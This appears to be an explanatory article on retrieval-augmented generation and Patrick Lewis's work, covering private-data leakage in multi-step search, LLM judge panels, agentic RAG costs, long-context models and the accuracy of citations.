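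A Wikipedia passage usually concerns one subject and has few typos, whereas an Enron e-mail may cover several unrelated matters, include part of a forwarded message and have typos throughout. Information about any one private person or project is also more scattered. In the passages that the training questions relied on, a private name appeared nine times on average, compared with four for a public one. E-mails also lack the hyperlinks that connect Wikipedia articles.

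A system trained on Wikipedia questions answered 62.3% of the questions in a Wikipedia test exactly right, but only 45.0% of those in ConcurrentQA. The two tests differed in their questions as well as their documents, so the e-mails may not account for the whole drop. Wikipedia is also much tidier than the web, so the contrast looks sharper than it would for a real search engine. Still, a company that buys a ready-made retriever is in much the same position as Arora and colleagues, because it rarely has thousands of labelled questions about its own files.

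#### How a search can leak a secret

Some questions need more than one search. On the Wikipedia test, a second round of retrieval raised the share of exactly correct answers by 26.4 percentage points. The usual method adds the text of a passage from the first round to the question, then searches again. This is harmless when all the documents are in one place, but if one index is private and another company hosts the other, the second search can send private text to that company.

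In the Weaviate Podcast notes, the host gives the example "Who is the father of our new CEO". Suppose the company has not announced the appointment. The system first finds the new CEO's name in the company's files, then sends that name to a public index to look for the father. Whoever runs the public index now has the name, and perhaps the text of the confidential memo it came from.

The order of the searches determines whether they can expose confidential information. Arora and colleagues contrast two questions that an employee might ask about an unreleased product. If the employee asks which of a competitor's new products resemble it, a system can search the public news first and then compare the results with internal files, so nothing confidential leaves the company. If the employee asks whether any company has ever released something similar, the system has to read the internal design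 first and then use it to search the public index.

Their solution borrows from the Bell–LaPadula model, a set of access rules that governments developed for classified documents. The first rule, document privacy, forbids a system from using private text to search a public index. The second, query privacy, is stricter and keeps a question inside the company if private files alone can answer it. The researchers tested this rule crudely, by searching only the private collection for every question. They also ran both tests on HotpotQA, an existing set of Wikipedia questions, after randomly labelling some articles private. The scores are percentages of exactly correct answers.

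| Restriction | HotpotQA | ConcurrentQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3 | 45.0 |
| Document privacy | 56.3 | 36.1 |
| Private collection only | 33.1 | 19.1 |

Document privacy reduced the number of correct answers on ConcurrentQA by about a fifth, which many companies would probably accept for sensitive files. The question about the chief executive's father would still go unanswered, because the public search could use only the original wording, which doesn't include the name. Even that wording would reveal that the company has a new chief executive.

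A company could avoid the problem by keeping its own copy of the public collection, which is practical for Wikipedia but not for the whole web. Arora and colleagues judged encrypted search too slow for questions that need several rounds of searching. Agentic RAG has made the risk more pressing, because a model that can search both internal files and the web may put a confidential name into a web query without anyone planning it.

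### Faithfulness, fluency and a panel of judges

The notes to the 2024 interview also list "balancing faithfulness and fluency". If an employee asks about annual leave and the retriever finds only the line "Leeds staff: 25 days", a faithful answer would be "25 days, if you work in Leeds." The answer "You get 25 days of annual leave, plus public holidays" sounds more natural, but it drops the condition and adds a benefit that the document doesn't mention. The addition comes from the model's parametric knowledge of what employers usually offer. Developers can't simply remove that knowledge, because the model's ability to write fluent sentences comes from the same training.

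Izacard and colleagues tested faithfulness by changing the index, as the RAG team had done with political leaders. They trained Atlas on questions with their 2017 answers, such as which football club Theo Walcott played for (Arsenal in 2017, Everton by 2020). With a 2017 index, Atlas gave the 2017 answer to 57.7% of the test questions. When they switched to a 2020 index without retraining, it gave the 2020 answer to 53.1% and the 2017 answer to 10.2%. Atlas mostly followed its documents, but the test used answers of only a few words, where fluency hardly matters.

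Longer answers are harder to score. A computer can check whether a response contains the expected words, but this check marks a correct date as wrong if the format differs. Cohere's researchers noticed this because their Command models tended to write dates in the British or Canadian style. Many developers instead use a strong language model to judge responses, which is expensive and lets that model's preferences affect the scores.

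*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), which lists Lewis as its last author, proposes replacing the single judge with a panel of three smaller models from different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The 2024 interview has a chapter on this proposal. Each model judges an answer without seeing the others' verdicts. For factual questions, each compares the answer with a reference and marks it correct or incorrect, and the majority apparently decides (the researchers call this "max voting"). For open-ended conversations, each gives a score from one to five, and the panel averages the scores.

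Verga and colleagues compared the verdicts with those of human annotators, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is how often the two sides agree and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. If a judge and a human agree on 90% of answers and would agree on 70% by chance, kappa is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

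| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 0.651 | 0.827 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three question sets. Its advantage over the best single small model was tiny, though, and on HotpotQA Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel. GPT-4's poor result on Natural Questions was partly due to its instructions. When the researchers told it not to "overthink" and to ignore whether the reference answer was true, its score rose from 0.627 to 0.725.

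The case for the panel is stronger on bias and cost. In one test, each judge that scored its own model's answers overrated them, relative to human ratings, by more than any other judge did. Across two sets of questions that require several searches, the panel's errors varied less overall than those of any single judge, with a standard deviation of 2.2 against 6.1 for GPT-3.5. At 2024 prices, the panel cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 and $30, seven to eight times as much. Cohere had an interest in the outcome, since it supplied one of the judges, several of the tested models and the human annotators.

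The study also doesn't measure whether answers are faithful to the retrieved documents, which is important for RAG. On the factual questions, the judges checked each answer against a reference instead, so a model that ignored its documents and answered correctly from memory would get full marks. The panel's agreement with humans on these questions is therefore no evidence that it can detect unfaithful answers.

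Later work casts doubt on how much a panel adds. A vote helps most when the judges make different mistakes. If nine judges are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time when they err independently, but only 80% of the time when they all make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine leading models from seven families and found that together they were worth only about two independent votes. The panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points lower than independent voting would have produced, and cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. The best single judge matched or beat the panel in every condition.

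Kohli's test used natural language inference, which means deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, rather than RAG answers. That task is close to checking whether a document supports an answer, so the result is a serious warning for anyone who wants to use a panel to measure faithfulness. It is also consistent with the narrow margins by which Verga and colleagues found that a panel beat the best small judge. A developer with some human-marked answers might do better to find the most accurate single judge first, and add others mainly when the answers come from the same model as that judge.

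## Conference talks and statements about the future of RAG

Lewis gave a keynote called "RAG, Past, Present, Future" at the KDD Cup 2024 workshop in Barcelona. It was the last of three keynotes, and the programme allotted him half an hour plus five minutes for questions. Only the abstract survives. In it, Lewis proposes to examine "what remains the same, what has changed" since the 2020 paper and where researchers should put their energy next, but he doesn't give his answers.

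Lewis makes one modest claim there, that the paper introduced the acronym and "helped to popularise RAG techniques". He doesn't say that it invented them, which is fair, given that REALM came earlier.

The other two keynotes give some idea of what the audience was discussing, but not of what Lewis said. According to the abstracts from KDD Cup 2024, Juan Sequeda reported that GPT-4 answered 16% of a set of insurance questions correctly when it queried a company database directly. Accuracy rose to 54% when the model queried a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between named things. A program then checked each query against the graph's rules and sent errors back to a model for repair, which raised accuracy to 72%. Mohit Iyyer was less optimistic about retrieval and argued that one well-known method of adding it may not improve a model's writing at all.

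### The other talks

Lewis gave an earlier talk to a research group at the National University of Singapore when he was a final-year doctoral student, probably in 2021. The abstract in WING-NUS's *Talk Info* describes PAQ, a collection of 65 million questions and answers that software generated in advance. A retriever called RePAQ finds the stored question closest to a new one and returns its answer. If the collection contains "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?", someone who asks for the novel's author gets "George Eliot" without any model having to read a passage.

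RePAQ could answer over a thousand questions a second, or fit into less than 500 megabytes. Its obvious weakness is questions that were not generated in advance. To address this, Lewis had RePAQ pass questions it was likely to get wrong to a slower, more accurate system. Together, the two systems were more accurate than the slower one alone and twice as fast. If RePAQ's own running time was negligible, it must have answered about half the questions itself.

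The University of Edinburgh seminar of February 2023 was about Atlas. Its abstract mostly repeats the paper's results, but also calls Atlas "much more interpretable" than very large models without retrieval. The Singapore abstract had made a similar point about stored answers. Lewis was therefore interested in answers that people can inspect long before the remark in TIME about footnotes.

The 2023 conference in Singapore was a separate event, and it remains unidentified. Merritt calls it only "a regional conference of database developers". Lewis's last confirmed public appearance is the podcast interview released in September 2024. The following September, 39 researchers, some of them from industry, met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany for a week-long seminar on RAG. Lewis is not among the speakers listed by Hagen, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation – The Future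 of Search?*

### "The future of generative AI"

That leaves two statements about the future on record. The first is Merritt's paraphrase of Lewis. Merritt wrote in 2023 that RAG had come to describe "a growing family of methods", found in hundreds of papers and dozens of commercial services, which Lewis believes represent the future of generative AI. Merritt gives no date for this prediction and doesn't specify what would count against it. It also concerns the whole family, so the decline of any one method would not refute it.

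The method that most companies used in 2023 has since become less common. IRDTA, which organises courses on deep learning, published lecture slides that divide RAG's history into three phases. In the first two, which run to the end of 2023, the components changed but the system still searched before answering. In the third, which began in 2024, the model can search repeatedly while it reasons.

Suppose an employee asks whether the company can cancel its contract with the Leeds office's caterer before March. A fixed system that searches only once may find a page about the Leeds canteen and a general cancellation policy, but miss the contract, which names the supplier without mentioning Leeds or catering. An agent can first find the caterer's name, then use it to search for the contract. If the contract refers to a later amendment, the agent can search for that too, because the number of searches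 isn't fixed in advance.

This loop of reasoning, acting and reading the result is often called ReAct, after an early system that used it. Summarizing earlier research, *MemRetriever* (2026) describes such loops as often better than answering in one go when a task requires outside information. Its own search agent chooses among three operations: searching serially when one query depends on the result of another, as with the caterer; running independent queries in parallel; and reviewing what it has found and discarding what doesn't help.

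The individual steps remain in use after this change. Dong, Sharma and colleagues (2026) taught a tutorial called "From Modular to Agentic Systems" in August 2026, and the presenters included Wen-tau Yih, a co-author of the 2020 paper. The ACM SIGKDD (2026) timetable allots 50 minutes to the separate parts of a RAG system and 30 to agentic RAG. The parts include deciding whether to search and rewriting the user's question as a better query. An agent still does both, but the model now makes decisions that a developer used to write into the program.

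Part of the 2020 training idea has also returned. Search-R1, a 2025 method, trains a model to decide what to search for and when by rewarding it for correct final answers. The 2020 system also learned from correct answers, but its training changed the question's embedding, whereas Search-R1's changes the queries that the model writes. Search-R1 is closer to Lewis's "trained system that had a retrieval index in the middle of it" than the untrained systems of 2023 were.

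#### What agents cost

Agentic search is more expensive, and part of the reason is simple arithmetic. If each search returns t tokens and the model rereads everything it has found before each new step, then after k searches it has read

$$t(1 + 2 + \dots + k) = \frac{t\,k(k+1)}{2}$$

tokens of retrieved text. Five searches of 2,000 tokens each come to 30,000, against 10,000 if one search had returned the same passages. Twenty searches come to 420,000. Providers can reduce the bill by storing the model's work on text it has already read, but the growth explains why researchers now study cost alongside accuracy, as in *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026).

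One remedy is to divide the work among several agents. *Tasks over Application Manuals* (2026) describes "agent harnesses", programs such as Claude Code that let a model plan and hand parts of a task to other agents, often each with its own input. Four agents making five searches each would read 120,000 tokens in total, plus whatever they report back, instead of the 420,000 read by one agent making all twenty searches. According to the same paper, neither RAG nor these agents were designed to stay consistent through a long series of decisions governed by a manual.

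An agent that decides when to search may fail to search when it needs to, whereas a fixed system always searches. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) concerns a similar failure, in which agents with a large library of written skills don't load the relevant ones.

### Could a model just read everything?

The main challenge to Lewis's prediction is that models can now take in very long texts. If a company's handbook fits into the prompt, a retriever can't help and may leave out the one page that matters. Some questions also require reading a whole collection, such as which complaint is most common among 200 customer letters. The five letters that best match the query can't answer that. This argument seems right for a single contract or a short handbook.

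The case for putting every document in the prompt weakens as the collection grows. Suppose employees ask a thousand questions a day about a million tokens of company documents. Reading everything for each question would take a billion tokens a day, whereas retrieving 5,000 tokens per question would take five million. Reusing stored computation narrows the price gap, but it doesn't help when the archive is too big for the prompt. Clavié raised that objection in the talk on hamel.dev.

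Longer inputs can also make answers worse. Qingyao Ai told the Dagstuhl seminar that adding documents raises the cost and can degrade performance, especially in complex reasoning. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that even when models could find all the relevant information, their performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew. It still fell when the researchers replaced the irrelevant text with blank space, which shows that distracting passages are not the only problem. The size of the loss will differ in newer models.

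Companies that sell retrieval naturally like this evidence. Expedite's *Beyond Context Limits*, an undated notice for a London hackathon with Cohere among the hosts, concludes from similar findings that "RAG is here to stay". Cohere promises "better answers from fewer tokens" with its Rerank 5 model, which picks out the most relevant passages from search results. Kiela, who then ran Contextual AI, made a related case for agents in 2025. The abstract of *Specialized RAG Agents* says that "garbage in; garbage out" still applies, because an agent needs the right company data to be useful. But the cost argument doesn't depend on these vendors, since anyone can check the sums.

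Ai's own solution, Parametric RAG, instead converts documents into additions to the model's weights, so the model doesn't need to read them in the prompt. Ai reports better results with less computation at run time, and further improvement when the method is combined with ordinary retrieval. If the method spreads, it will make the distinction that Lewis and colleagues drew in 2020 between knowledge in the weights and knowledge in an index less clear.

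Long inputs and retrieval hardly compete, because an agent that searches twenty times builds up a long input that it then has to handle. *Boosting Deepresearch and LongContext Ability with Self-Generated Deepresearch Rollouts Traces* (2026) found that models with stronger long-input ability also changed how they preferred to use their tools. Models will most likely search first and then read far more of what they find than the five or ten passages that systems read in 2020.

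The broad form of Lewis's reported belief has therefore held up well. Specialists are divided on whether RAG will also replace the ordinary list of search results. Of the 30 Dagstuhl participants who answered this question before the seminar, 16 said no and 13 said yes, many with qualifications.

### A world with footnotes

The second statement, mostly a direct quotation, comes from a TIME profile published in September 2024, which reported that Lewis hoped everything might one day come "with footnotes that you can investigate if you want". Booth introduced the remark by describing Lewis's work at Cohere on systems that cite their sources. Below the profile, TIME disclosed that Cohere's investors include Salesforce, whose chief executive, Marc Benioff, owns the magazine. This connection is a reason to discount the flattering context, but it hardly affects what Lewis said.

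Merritt had used the same image ten months earlier, comparing RAG's sources to "footnotes in a research paper" in his own words rather than Lewis's. He added that footnotes let users check any claim and that this builds trust. Lewis's version is more careful, because he asks only that people be able to check.

Assistants now show sources. Hagen, Mothe and colleagues describe a change from "ten blue links" to a text with references, which began with You.com, Neeva and Bing Chat and spread to Google, Perplexity and Baidu. By 2024, Cohere was selling the same feature to businesses. That year its employee Vivek Muppalla presented models that return citations with their answers, in a talk summarised by AI Engineer.

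A citation is of little use if the cited page doesn't support the claim. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in answers to medical questions. They split each model's answers into separate statements, had a language model check whether the cited pages supported them, and had doctors verify a sample of the verdicts. With GPT-4o and web search, about 30% of statements had no support in the cited sources, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement. The other systems they tested did worse, with up to 90% of answers not fully supported.

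GPT-4o is several generations old, so these figures shouldn't be read as the error rate of a current assistant. This kind of failure still matters because a link to a real page on the right subject looks the same to a reader whether or not the page contains the claim. An unsupported statement may also be true, if the model learned it in training and attached the nearest available source, but the footnote still doesn't help someone who wants to investigate.

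Few people seem to open the sources cited in AI summaries. The Pew Research Center (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*. When a results page had a summary, they clicked on a source inside it in 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because the two groups of searches were not identical. Some people also have no need to open a source, such as those looking up a film's running time. A doctor or lawyer using a company's own assistant might check much more often.

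Lewis said "if you want", so the hope is compatible with rare clicks. But rare clicks undermine Merritt's claim about trust, since readers who never open a footnote may trust an answer simply because it has one. Publishers also lose a visitor each time the summary is enough, and some have gone to court over RAG, as Rijo discusses.

One Dagstuhl working group wanted to reverse the technique with "generation-augmented retrieval", in which the model would help people find and engage with sources instead of replacing those sources with a written answer. This would lose much of RAG's convenience, and it isn't obvious that many users would choose it. For those who stay with written answers, making citations more accurate would probably help more than adding more of them, because the few readers who check could then rely on what they find.
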